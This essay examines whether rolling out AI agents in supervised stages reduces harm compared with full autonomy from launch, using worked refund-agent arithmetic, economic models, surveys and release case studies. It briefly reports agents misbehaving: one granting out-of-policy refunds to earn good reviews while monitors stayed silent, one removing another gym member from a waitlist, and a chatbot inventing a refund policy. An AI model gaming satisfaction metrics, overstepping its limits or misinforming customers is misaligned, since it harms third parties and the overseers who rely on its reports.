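# Does Staged Deployment of AI Systems Reduce Long-Term Harm? The Evidence Compared with Full Autonomy from the Start

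## What is being compared: stages, autonomy and harm

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in steps, each of which extends its use or gives it more autonomy, and deciding after each step whether to go on. The alternative is full autonomy from the start, where the system handles all its intended cases without human approval from the first day. The choice matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as paying refunds or changing bookings as well as answering questions.

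Advice heavily favours staged deployment over full autonomy from the start. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages, from agents that only recommend to agents that run on their own inside policy limits, and makes progress depend on "demonstrated reliability". *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) says that skipping stages "would risk premature deployment and loss of confidence". Some regulators offer a sandbox, which Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* as a small, time-limited trial in the real market, under relaxed rules but with safeguards. They also note that a product that does well in the trial may work badly at large scale in another context. Whether following the advice reduces harm over the years is an empirical question, but it must be defined much more precisely before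 any evidence can help answer it.

### One refund agent, two first years

An online shop that receives 10,000 refund requests a month could buy an AI agent to decide them. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes an agent that can look up an order, process the refund and update the customer's record without an employee. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported further additions to the same product line.

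With full autonomy from the start, the agent goes live on 1 January for every customer and every kind of request. It reads the message, checks the order, and pays or refuses. Employees see a log and any complaints.

On the staged path, the agent receives one request in ten from January to March and only drafts decisions, which an employee approves or changes. This is a supervised stage, a period in which people approve, monitor or check the system's actions before it gets more freedom. At the end of March, the managers apply a promotion rule, the test a system must pass before it moves to a stage with more autonomy. The rule might require that fewer than three drafts in a hundred needed correcting. From April to June, the agent decides alone on requests below $50, about half of the total, and employees handle the rest. In July, after passing a second test, it decides all requests alone, and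 from then on it has the same freedom as on the other path.

### Four things that can be staged

The staged shop changed access, share of cases, tasks and autonomy at once. Access is which customers can reach the agent. Share of cases is the proportion of those customers' requests that go to the agent rather than to people. Tasks are what the agent may do; answering a question about a refund and paying one are different tasks. Autonomy is how much of a task the agent may do without anybody's approval.

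Real rollouts move along these dimensions separately. Airbnb first tested its customer-service bot on certain queries only, then began a wider release in April 2025. The bot had reached half of the company's US users by the first-quarter earnings call, according to BusinessGhana's *Airbnb is rolling out an AI service bot*. Fortune (2025) reported that all US users had it in English in May, and that in October Airbnb added buttons that let customers change or cancel a reservation. These steps expanded access and the bot's tasks, but they don't determine how much it may do without approval.

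Autonomy can also vary while the task stays the same. AWS announced its self-service refund agent in November 2025. On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) presented another agent that pulls the order history, calculates the refund and starts the return while guiding a human representative through the conversation.

A shop might open its AI agent to every customer on day one but have an employee approve every payment. Another might let the agent pay without approval but offer it to only one customer in a hundred. The first shop restricts the agent's autonomy, while the second restricts access to it. Both could accurately call this a "phased rollout", but in a medical trial they would count as different treatments. A study that pools them estimates the average effect of the mixture, which is a poor guide to either if only one works.

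Not every increase in autonomy counts as a stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users automatically approve an agent's actions more often, though they also interrupt it more often. This differs from the practice the advice recommends because autonomy can grow through each user's habits, without a promotion rule or a decision.

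### Levels of autonomy

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found three kinds of autonomy scale in use. Some grade a system by how many tasks it performs without oversight, others by the role the AI plays, and others by the role left to the user. The third kind is the most useful here because it separates autonomy from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. This scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and colleagues (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can choose it for a given system in a given environment.

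They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched has low agency and high autonomy. This distinction matches the one above between which tasks a system may do and how much it may do without approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the level of autonomy changes the result. A user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. If it had been allowed only to report, it would have returned a list.

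Feng and colleagues name five roles for the user, meaning whoever issues the request. In the shop, the customer makes the request but an employee oversees the agent. In the table, the employee therefore takes the user's place.

| Role | What the person does | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and decides, and calls on the agent for help | The employee works the case and asks the agent to find the order |
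| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent checks the order while the employee writes to the customer |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads | The agent runs the case and asks how to treat a late claim |
| Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off | The agent pays alone but stops for a signature above $500 |
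| Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off | The agent decides every case |

Full autonomy from the start puts the employee in the observer's role on launch day.

Studies of companies tend to use broader categories. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) sorts 51 business deployments by how people oversaw them. In the approval model, the AI does the work and a person reviews and approves every output before it takes effect. In the escalation model, the AI handles at least 80% of cases alone, and people review only the exceptions or a sample of no more than 20%. In the collaboration model, a person and the AI work together on each task throughout. One food-delivery company in the study clearly fits the escalation model. Its head of AI said that an agent fully automates 90 to 95% of complaints about missing or faulty orders. CX Dive reported that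 Airbnb's bot must also recognise when to pass a call to a live agent.

Despite the name, Feng and colleagues' "approver" role is much closer to escalation than to the approval model, because the agent contacts that person only at obstacles and consequential actions. The approval model, in which a person approves every output, belongs near the bottom of their scale.

Both models can also run in one system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task, tool and company policy, so the shop could use escalation for socks and approval for jewellery. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that approving each action is impossible "by construction" once an agent plans and acts across a long task. An employee can approve a refund because it is a single decision. For an agent that works for hours on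 a company's software, the employee may have to approve a plan instead, so its supervised stage would involve looser oversight than one for refunds.

### The question as a counterfactual

With the two paths described, the quantity of interest is easy to write down. Let *H*<sub>A</sub>(*T*) be the total harm over a fixed period *T* if the system takes the staged path, and *H*<sub>B</sub>(*T*) the total if the same system, in the same setting, has full autonomy from the start. Then

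*D*(*T*) = *H*<sub>A</sub>(*T*) − *H*<sub>B</sub>(*T*),

and staging reduces harm when *D* is negative. Harm here means realised harm, which a real party suffered, as opposed to a weakness that showed up in a test. For any one shop only one of the two totals ever comes into being. The other is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same system in the same setting on the other path.

An example with invented numbers shows what belongs in the sum. The harm is wrongful refusals, and the agent working alone wrongly refuses 2 requests in 100 all year. Full autonomy therefore produces 200 wrongful refusals a month, or 2,400 in the year. On the staged path, employees wrongly refuse 1 request in 100, and the employee checking the agent's drafts catches half of its wrongful refusals. This path produces 100 wrongful refusals a month from January to March, 150 a month from April to June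 and 200 a month from July on, or 1,950 in the year, so *D* is 1,950 − 2,400 = −450.

If the employees are instead less accurate than the agent, and wrongly refuse 3 requests in 100, the first two monthly figures rise to 280 and 250, the year's total rises to 2,790, and *D* is +390. Staging now increases harm because it leaves decisions with the less accurate employees for longer. The agent makes the same mistakes in both versions. The answer reversed because the employees' error rate changed, and a record of AI failures would not include that rate.

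In both versions, the whole difference arises in the first half of the year, so a study that began counting in July, when the staged agent reached full freedom, would find no difference. Counting therefore has to start at launch on both paths. "The same system" likewise means the same version at launch. If the employees' corrections lead the developers to improve the agent in April, that improvement is part of the effect of staging.

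The comparison also has to cover a long enough period. Feng and colleagues note that some harms of autonomous AI appear at once, such as scams and leaks of private information, while others appear gradually, such as the loss of human skill. After some years, employees who stop deciding refunds may be unable to spot a bad decision. Long-term harm means all harm during a system's period of use, including these slow effects, so a one-year count would miss much of it.

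### Comparing different systems

Nobody can observe the same AI deployment both introduced in stages and given full autonomy from the start, so researchers compare different systems. Such a comparison can be misleading even when every number in it is correct.

Confounding arises when a third factor affects both the choice of path and the outcome. A sock shop may risk full autonomy where a jeweller would not, and its errors would harm customers less on either path. Confounding also affects the business deployments that Pereira and colleagues studied. Productivity gains were larger under escalation than under approval, but companies typically use escalation for high-volume work whose mistakes they can correct, and keep approval for regulated or high-stakes work. The researchers acknowledge that this difference in tasks explains part of the gap in productivity gains.

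Selection bias comes from which cases enter the data. Pereira and colleagues included only deployments that were delivering measurable value, so a company that switched off its agent after a disastrous month would not appear. Wang and colleagues instead studied 695 publicly documented failures. These may over-represent severe outcomes and consumer products, and they seldom include failures that a company caught internally.

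Randomisation deals with confounding by taking the choice of path away from the people who run the system. Suppose 200 shops are about to install the same refund agent, and a researcher tosses a coin to assign each shop to the staged path or to full autonomy. The toss is unrelated to what a shop sells or how careful its managers are, so the two groups start out alike on average, and a later difference in harm that is too large to be explained by chance comes from the path. The researcher must still follow every shop to the end of the study, including those that abandon the agent, or selection bias returns. No known study has done this with AI systems and tracked the harm for years, so most of the evidence is indirect.

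### What studies measure

Most studies measure something other than *H*. Productivity is the work done per hour or per dollar. Time to return on investment is how long it takes for a company's savings to cover what it spent. Errors are wrong outputs, and incidents are failures that somebody noticed and recorded. Harm to third parties is harm suffered by people who neither run the system nor chose it, such as the shop's customers.

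Errors and incidents are related to harm, but only loosely. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the way automation spreads a failure into harm. A wrong decision costs the customer nothing if an employee corrects it in a draft, but the customer loses money if the agent carries it out. Two shops with equal error rates can therefore differ widely in harm. Incident counts also depend on someone noticing the error, so a wrongful refusal that the customer accepts goes uncounted.

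Productivity and return on investment are less direct measures of harm because they track results for the company. Airbnb's chief executive reported that the bot had cut the number of people needing a live agent by 15%, but that figure alone doesn't distinguish customers whose problems the bot solved from those who gave up. An IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, cited by Fortune (2025), found that only one in four AI projects delivered the return it promised, but a project can fall short of its promised return without harming anyone.

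Even customer satisfaction can be a misleading measure. TinyFish, an AI company, retells a case from an IBM executive in which a customer-service agent began granting refunds outside company policy because refunds brought good reviews. Satisfaction scores rose, and no monitor raised an alarm. The account is second-hand, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. The company bore the loss in that case, but perhaps more often other people do. Fortune recalled that Air Canada's chatbot misled passengers by telling them about a refund policy that did not exist.

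Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person harmed and the person who must repair the damage are often different people. In one of their cases, an agent reportedly exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from the waiting list, which got its user's task done quickly. The refund agent can produce the same conflict on a larger scale, because the shop saves the price of the goods each time a customer accepts a wrongful refusal.

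## How a limited first stage could reduce harm, and which harms it misses

A refund agent that handles one request in ten can harm about a tenth as many customers as one that handles them all. That protection ends when the limited stage ends, and if nothing else has changed, the agent then makes the same kinds of mistakes across all requests. Staging reduces harm for longer only if a fault appears during the limited stage, somebody notices it, the developers correct it, and the correction holds when the system gets more users or more freedom. Otherwise, staging mostly delays the harm.

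### The chance that a fault appears

Suppose an AI agent could handle 50,000 cases a month, and a fault in it causes harm in 1 case in 1,000. If the company gives it full autonomy from the start and takes two months to notice and correct the fault, the agent will handle 100,000 cases in that time and cause about 100 harms. If the company instead starts with 2% of the cases and takes just as long to correct the fault, the agent will handle 2,000 cases and cause about 2 harms, so the limited stage prevents about 98.

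This only works if the fault shows itself within the 2,000 cases. If every case has the same probability *p* of harm, and the cases are independent of each other, the chance that *n* cases contain at least one harm is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Here a single case goes well with probability 0.999. All 2,000 go well with probability 0.999<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 14%, which leaves an 86% chance of at least one harm. The chance falls quickly as harms become rarer:

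| Harm rate | Expected harms in 2,000 cases | Chance of at least one | Expected harms in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 86% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 1 |

Missing the rarest fault matters little if the harm is one wrongly refused pair of socks in 100,000 cases, but it does matter if the harm is a death. Lengthening the stage is rarely practical. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 100,000 cases, the company would need about 300,000 cases, which would take 25 years at 1,000 a month.

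The example also assumed that correction takes two months on either path, which favours staging. Wider use can reveal a fault sooner. At 50,000 cases a month, the fault causes one or two harms a day, and complaints might begin in the first week. If the company corrected the fault by the end of that week, full autonomy would have caused about 12 harms. The staged path might take the whole two months to produce 2 harms, so it would prevent about 10 harms instead of 98. Limited exposure mostly helps by reducing the harm done between the first harm and the correction, so staging helps least where a company can react very quickly.

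### What a clean trial rules out

Managers usually have to decide on expansion after a stage in which nothing went wrong. A clean record of *n* cases doesn't show that the harm rate is zero, but it does make high rates implausible. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 2,000 cases without harm, the limit is 0.15%, or 1 in 667, so a company that saw no harm in the stage above couldn't rule out the fault that harms 1 person in 1,000.

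A pilot in Utah shows how the rule applies when an AI gains autonomy in stages. The state lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions only after it has made them, and after that they check a weekly sample.

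If the physicians find no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the highest plausible rate of harmful prescriptions is about 3%. If they still find none after 500 patients, it is about 0.6%, or 6 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower. But if the service went on to treat 100,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would mean 600 harmful prescriptions, and the review of 500 patients couldn't rule that out. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients with no harmful prescriptions.

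Even these limits assume that a reviewer would recognise any harmful prescription. A doctor can spot an unsuitable drug by reading the file, but a skin reaction that starts three weeks later will be noticed only if someone hears from the patient. The pilot also restricts the AI to a short list of topical treatments. This may protect patients more than the reviews do, because it limits the harm a wrong prescription can cause, even when the error is too rare to appear among 500 people.

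### Noticing and correcting

The calculations so far apply only if people notice every harm. If they notice one harm in four, a fault that causes harm in 1 case in 1,000 produces a noticed harm in 1 case in 4,000. The chance of detecting the fault in 2,000 cases falls from 86% to 39%. A supervised stage should improve these odds because an employee reads each draft, although review can weaken as the work becomes routine.

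People also have to recognise that the system caused the harm, which is difficult when the same kind of harm occurred before the system was introduced. Suppose employees wrongly refuse 1 refund in 1,000 and the agent wrongly refuses 2. A few wrongful refusals in a 2,000-case stage would not show whether the agent was worse than the employees. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test at the 5% significance level, the shop would need roughly 23,500 cases decided by employees and as many decided by the agent. A small stage is much better at exposing failures that employees would never produce, such as paying the same refund forty times.

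Time sets another limit. A three-month stage will end before any gradual loss of employees' skill is visible, however many requests it includes.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that switching back to the previous version after finding a fault restores the agent's configuration but can't reverse its external actions. The shop can reinstall last week's refund agent, but it may not recover money that the faulty version paid to a fraudster. For agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools, Lonkar proposes that each revision first pass tests on cases that weren't used to produce it. The revision would then go through a "canary" deployment, in which it handles a limited amount of work while engineers watch for trouble.

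If developers use the failures from a first stage to repair the agent, they can't also use those cases as independent evidence that the repaired agent works. Nor can they simply count the old version's clean cases, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Strictly, the count in the rule of three starts again at zero. A company that updates its agent every month and handles 1,000 cases a month would never get the upper limit on the failure rate for any single version below 0.3%.

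Small losses can also add up. If the company lets each update be one percentage point worse than its predecessor at some task, five updates can lower performance by five points without any of them failing the comparison. Lonkar therefore compares important abilities with those of a fixed older version and limits how much can be lost each time that reference version changes. Lonkar supports the scheme with a mathematical argument and an illustrative simulation, but has not tested it on a real agent.

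### Harms that need scale

A correction that works for 2,000 customers can still fail for 50,000, as Lu and colleagues warned about products that do well in a regulatory sandbox. Sometimes this is because the later customers speak other languages, or because the first stage ran in spring and the problems come with Christmas returns. In principle, a company can address this by choosing first cases that resemble the later ones.

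Other harms appear only at a large scale, so a limited stage would miss them whichever cases it included. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) separates three levels of evaluation: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society and institutions once it is widely used. With misinformation, for example, a test of the system can measure how often it produces false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on the reader and the context, so researchers have to observe users. Whether public trust in the media declines depends on many other factors, including fact-checkers and norms for sharing information. A limited release could help answer the first two questions, but not the third, because a few thousand users are too few to change a country's trust in its media.

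Shared technology creates a similar problem. *From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph chapter on AI agents and financial stability, considers a "fleet" of agents built on one foundation model, the large general model that supplies their abilities. Each agent may look acceptable on its own while the fleet exceeds the risk an institution can tolerate, because the agents may fail together.

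Cases are not independent when many shops use the same model. Suppose 100 shops each complete a trial of 2,000 refunds without harm. Pooling the trials gives 200,000 cases and, by the rule of three, an upper limit of 1.5 harms per 100,000 refunds. But if the model's supplier then issues a faulty update, every shop's agent could begin wrongly refusing refunds on the same day, and the trials would contain no information about that failure. For failures with a common cause, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of updates the shops have been through than to the number of refunds they have processed.

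### Does learning require wide use?

If some harms become apparent only in wide use, a cautious rollout also delays their discovery. Economists who have modelled this trade-off give conflicting advice, mainly because they assume different sources of information about these harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability that the new technology will turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event that they call a disaster. If it happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. In their model, a sector should adopt the new technology only when

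gain in current output > *μλη* × loss after a disaster.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will eventually occur, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector would be unable to stop using the technology. The loss includes the damage and the output that the sector would have had with the old technology. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls. The sectors where misuse would do the least damage therefore switch first, and the others follow as *μ* falls further. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and accelerates later.

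Their numerical example assumes a 20% probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back to the old technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year. With growth of 3.8%, it takes almost 60, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Adoption is slow partly because the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety. Twenty years without one lower the probability only from 20% to about 8%.

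In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by temporarily barring the technology from the sectors where it could do the most damage. This kind of staging extends a technology from one part of the economy to another, so it resembles staging by task more than a gradual increase in one agent's autonomy.

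Their result depends heavily on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. Under this assumption, waiting reduces output but doesn't slow learning. They say they made the assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge at the end that early adoption may increase the risks or help people learn about them.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. Its model has two periods, and an imaginary planner decides how widely society uses AI in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of full use in that period. Using AI at 30% of full scale therefore gives a 30% chance of discovering the harm, and full use makes discovery certain.

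In an example with invented numbers, full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The planner thinks there is a 30% chance that it is harmful. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, but the planner also learns from it whether to continue. If AI proves safe, which has a 70% chance, the second period brings another benefit of 1, discounted to 0.9 because it comes later. This adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the total is +0.43 and immediate full adoption is better than never adopting. This conclusion holds only if society can stop using AI when the harm appears. If adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that an optimistic planner should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want some early use to learn from it.

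Gans's planner weighs benefits against damage, and so may accept more harm in exchange for more benefit. A small extension of his model isolates the harm. Suppose AI really is harmful, and the planner moves to full use in the second period unless the harm has come to light. Let *x* be the share of full use in the first period, *s* the chance that this much use reveals the harm, and *d* the damage from one period of full use. The expected damage over both periods is

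*xd* + (1 − *s*)*d*.

Under Gans's assumption, *s* equals *x*, and the sum is *d* whatever the planner does, so starting small only moves the harm from the first period to the second. If instead a first stage at 5% of full use had a 95% chance of revealing the harm, the sum would be 0.05*d* + 0.05*d*, a tenth of the damage from full use at once. Staging reduces harm in this model only if the first stage's chance of revealing the harm is greater than its share of full use.

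The earlier example contains both situations. The limited stage covered 2,000 of 100,000 cases, or 2%. It had an 86% chance of revealing a fault that harms 1 person in 1,000, which is a high chance for so little exposure. For a fault that harms 1 in 100,000, the chance was only 2%, in line with Gans's assumption. The models therefore disagree partly over which harms to consider. Small stages work well for finding common faults, but they reveal little more about rare faults than their size would suggest, and nothing about harms that occur only at scale.

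In a 2024 article for Business and Finance, Gans argued for small-scale experiments that could reveal harms while the damage can still be limited. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds such experiments into a policy in which a regulator either releases an algorithm immediately or tries it in a sandbox, then decides after a trial whether to release or withdraw it. This policy achieves the best outcome for society in their model, although it doesn't require a trial for every algorithm.

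None of these models uses data on harm from actual AI deployments. They show that whether a limited first stage reduces harm depends on how common the harm is, how visible it is in a small trial, and whether people can reverse what they have done.

### What experts expect from staged deployment

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks to assess 27 safety measures from the literature, and 76 took part. One of the measures was "deploying powerful models in stages". The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks if the providers of large general-purpose models applied it.

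More than half of the respondents strongly or somewhat agreed that it would reduce each risk. They approved of most measures, so its rank is more informative than its level of agreement. The last column gives the agreement for incident reporting and security information sharing, one of the most popular measures.

| Risk | Agree that staged deployment would reduce it | Rank among 27 measures | Agree for incident reporting |
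|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% | 21st | 91% |
| Harm to democratic processes | 51% | 14th | 72% |
| CBRN risks | 62% | 22nd | 91% |
| Bias and discrimination | 58% | 14th | 70% |

Staged deployment ranked in the middle of the list for democracy and discrimination and near the bottom for infrastructure and CBRN risks. This is only modest support for a practice that much of the published guidance recommends. The ranking fits the arithmetic fairly well, because an attack on a power grid or the making of a biological weapon is rare but enormously damaging, and is unlikely to happen during a small first stage. Biased answers are much more frequent, so a small stage is more likely to include some.

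These ratings are opinions about effectiveness under favourable conditions. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Every respondent rated all four risks, so most ratings of the effect on CBRN risks came from people with other specialities. Only 8% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited, so the survey includes few views from people who run deployments. Because the measure concerns the release of powerful models, the ratings apply more clearly to staged access than to the gradual promotion of a refund agent.

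The experts' written comments included three objections to staged deployment: some harms appear only at scale, people who intend to misuse a model can wait for the wider release, and an uneventful first stage can give false assurance.

A longer first stage wouldn't solve the problem of deliberate misuse. The formula for detection assumes that harm occurs by accident, with a fixed probability in each case, but fraudsters choose when to strike. They have good reason to leave an agent alone while it handles 2% of requests and an employee reads every draft. The first stage would then show no fraud because of the supervision, and the attacks would begin after the supervision ended. A company can partly compensate by paying testers to attack the system during the trial, though they may be less inventive than real fraudsters.

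A limited first stage can create false assurance even without an adversary. A manager who would have watched a new agent closely for a year may relax after three months without an incident, although by the rule of three, that record is weak evidence that rare harms won't occur. Systems that pass a first stage are also a selected group, which makes it harder to compare them with systems that never had one.

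### Two restricted releases

OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 was an early and much-discussed case of staged access. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, records what OpenAI and its partners learned in the meantime. People found the model's text fairly credible, automatic detectors could identify much of it but not all, and the text reflected biases in the training data. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

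This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse. The model may have been less useful to propagandists than OpenAI feared, or they may have used it without anybody noticing. The restriction was also incomplete, because two computer-science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of the full model in August. No comparable model of the time was released in full immediately, so we can't compare the delayed release with an immediate one.

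In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. This could reduce harm even if nobody found a fault in the model, because defenders had time to repair their systems before attackers got a similarly capable tool. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

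The review is evidence of what the model could do, but not of how many attacks the restriction prevented. No one released an unrestricted Mythos Preview in April for comparison. Anthropic did make a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, generally available on 9 June, but with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If attacks with Fable 5 turned out to be rare, the reason could be the defenders' head start, the safeguards or a lack of interest among attackers.

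## What company surveys report about oversight, speed and errors

A survey can cover hundreds of companies that chose different levels of oversight, unlike a single release such as GPT-2's. The most useful survey here is from Salesforce, a business-software company that sells AI agents, because it reports both speed and errors for companies with more and less oversight.

Salesforce's *New Study of 2,025 Agentic AI Leaders* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 2,025 people in 20 countries who influence their company's purchases of AI agents. Of these, 30% worked at companies that had fully deployed agents, 47% at companies piloting them and 23% at companies still evaluating them. Most of the findings come from the first group, about 600 people, and all the outcomes are self-reported.

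Firms with lighter governance reported a positive return on investment after 7.2 months, compared with 9.3 months for firms with heavier governance. Salesforce uses "governance" to mean structures such as real-time monitoring, audit logs and rules for passing a case to a person. Among firms with below-average governance, 32% discovered an agent operating outside its limits only after a consequential error, compared with 18% of firms with above-average governance.

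Salesforce calls this "a genuine tradeoff" for many firms, because those that launch with light governance probably earn sooner but notice trouble later. That seems sensible, since controls take time and money, and monitoring is meant to catch errors early. Of the respondents whose AI projects had slowed, stalled or failed, 38% named stronger governance and escalation rules among the things they would do differently. But the trade-off is about how much governance a firm has, not whether it deployed its agent in stages.

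### Governance and staging are different things

A company that doesn't stage its deployment can score higher on a count of governance structures than one that does. For example, a shop could give its refund agent every request on the first day, without approval, and still have monitoring, audit logs and an escalation rule. A shop that stages its deployment could start with one request in ten and have an employee approve each draft, but have no monitoring software.

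The survey also contains almost no firms with full autonomy. Salesforce's companion article, *What 2,000 Leaders Told Us About Winning With Agentic AI*, reports that only 1 to 2% of deployers, or 6 to 12 firms out of 600, run agents without any human involvement. If 3 of 12 such firms had discovered an error late, the rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57%.

Other surveys found much higher rates of full autonomy. In a survey of 518 US executives for Zapier, which sells automation software, 15% said their company gives AI full autonomy (Gillespie, 2026, *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*). The figure was 13% in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, according to The Paypers. Different definitions probably explain much of the difference. Salesforce's category excludes any human involvement, while Zapier's covers tasks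 that run without human approval and so could include a company where someone reads the log every evening.

Even a survey of many firms with fully autonomous agents wouldn't be enough to show whether staged deployment reduces harm, because it records each firm's arrangements on only one date. An agent that works alone in May 2026 may have needed human approval for its actions during the previous year.

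Governance also changes after launch. Salesforce's deployers averaged two governance structures before launch and three after it. *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, by Boileau, De Pommerol and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in a survey of 130 chief information and technology officers by the consultancy Oliver Wyman. Only 27% had bought or built a governance platform before their first agent existed, and 60% were adding governance to agents they already had. Controls that a firm adds after discovering an error can't have affected how it discovered that error.

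Salesforce's evidence on scope relates more closely to staging, because a narrow use case limits the agent's tasks, as a first stage might. When Salesforce asked deployers what had made their most autonomous agents succeed, 36% credited a narrow use case, 36% credited clean data, and about 30% credited the quality of the model. Salesforce describes these factors as the "most predictive" of success, but the percentages reflect the opinions of firms that had deployed agents. To learn whether a narrow use case predicts success, Salesforce would also need to know how many failed projects had a narrow use case.

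The headline finding, that the first to launch aren't the fastest to profit, comes from comparing industries. Professional and business services had one of the smallest shares of firms with full deployments but reached a return in 6.5 months, while high tech had one of the largest shares and took 10.1 months. In industries where few firms have deployed, those firms may have had the easiest tasks. These averages don't show whether a cautious firm did better than a hasty competitor in the same industry.

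### What the errors and months measure

The 32% and 18% figures measure late discovery, and either could result from many errors or few. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms with light governance and 100 with heavy governance, agents stray outside their limits at 40 of the lightly governed firms, and 32 of these firms find out only after damage. Agents stray at 90 of the heavily governed firms, but 72 notice in time and the other 18 find out only after damage. More than twice as many heavily governed firms then have straying agents, yet fewer report late discoveries. The percentages could also be the same if heavy governance had prevented most of the errors.

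They also count firms rather than errors, so a firm with one wrong payment of $500 counts the same as a firm that wrongly refused a thousand refunds. A firm that never discovers its agent's errors isn't included in the 32%.

The cost of the controls could explain the whole difference in how many months it takes to reach a positive return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent costs $360,000 to set up and saves a firm $50,000 a month. It pays for itself in 7.2 months. If the firm also spends $105,000 on monitoring and review, the agent takes 9.3 months to pay for itself, even though it works just as well.

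If the controls really lower the chance of a late discovery from 32% to 18%, they prevent about one for every seven firms that install them, at a cost of about $750,000 for each one prevented. A firm would profit from the controls if a late discovery costs it more than that on average. This calculation leaves out any losses that its customers bear.

The 7.2-month payback figure excludes agents that never paid for themselves. If light governance led more firms to abandon their agents, the figure would not reflect those failures. The same kind of selection affects Pereira and colleagues' collection of successful deployments.

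### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

The risk ratio for late discovery is 32/18, or 1.78, so lightly governed firms were 78% more likely to report it. The E-value, a measure that Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, gives the minimum strength that a confounding factor would need to explain this difference by itself:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.78 + √(1.78 × 0.78) ≈ 2.95.

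If the factor is equally strongly linked to governance and to late discovery, it must be at least 2.95 times as common among lightly governed firms and make late discovery at least 2.95 times as likely. If one link is weaker than that, the other must be stronger.

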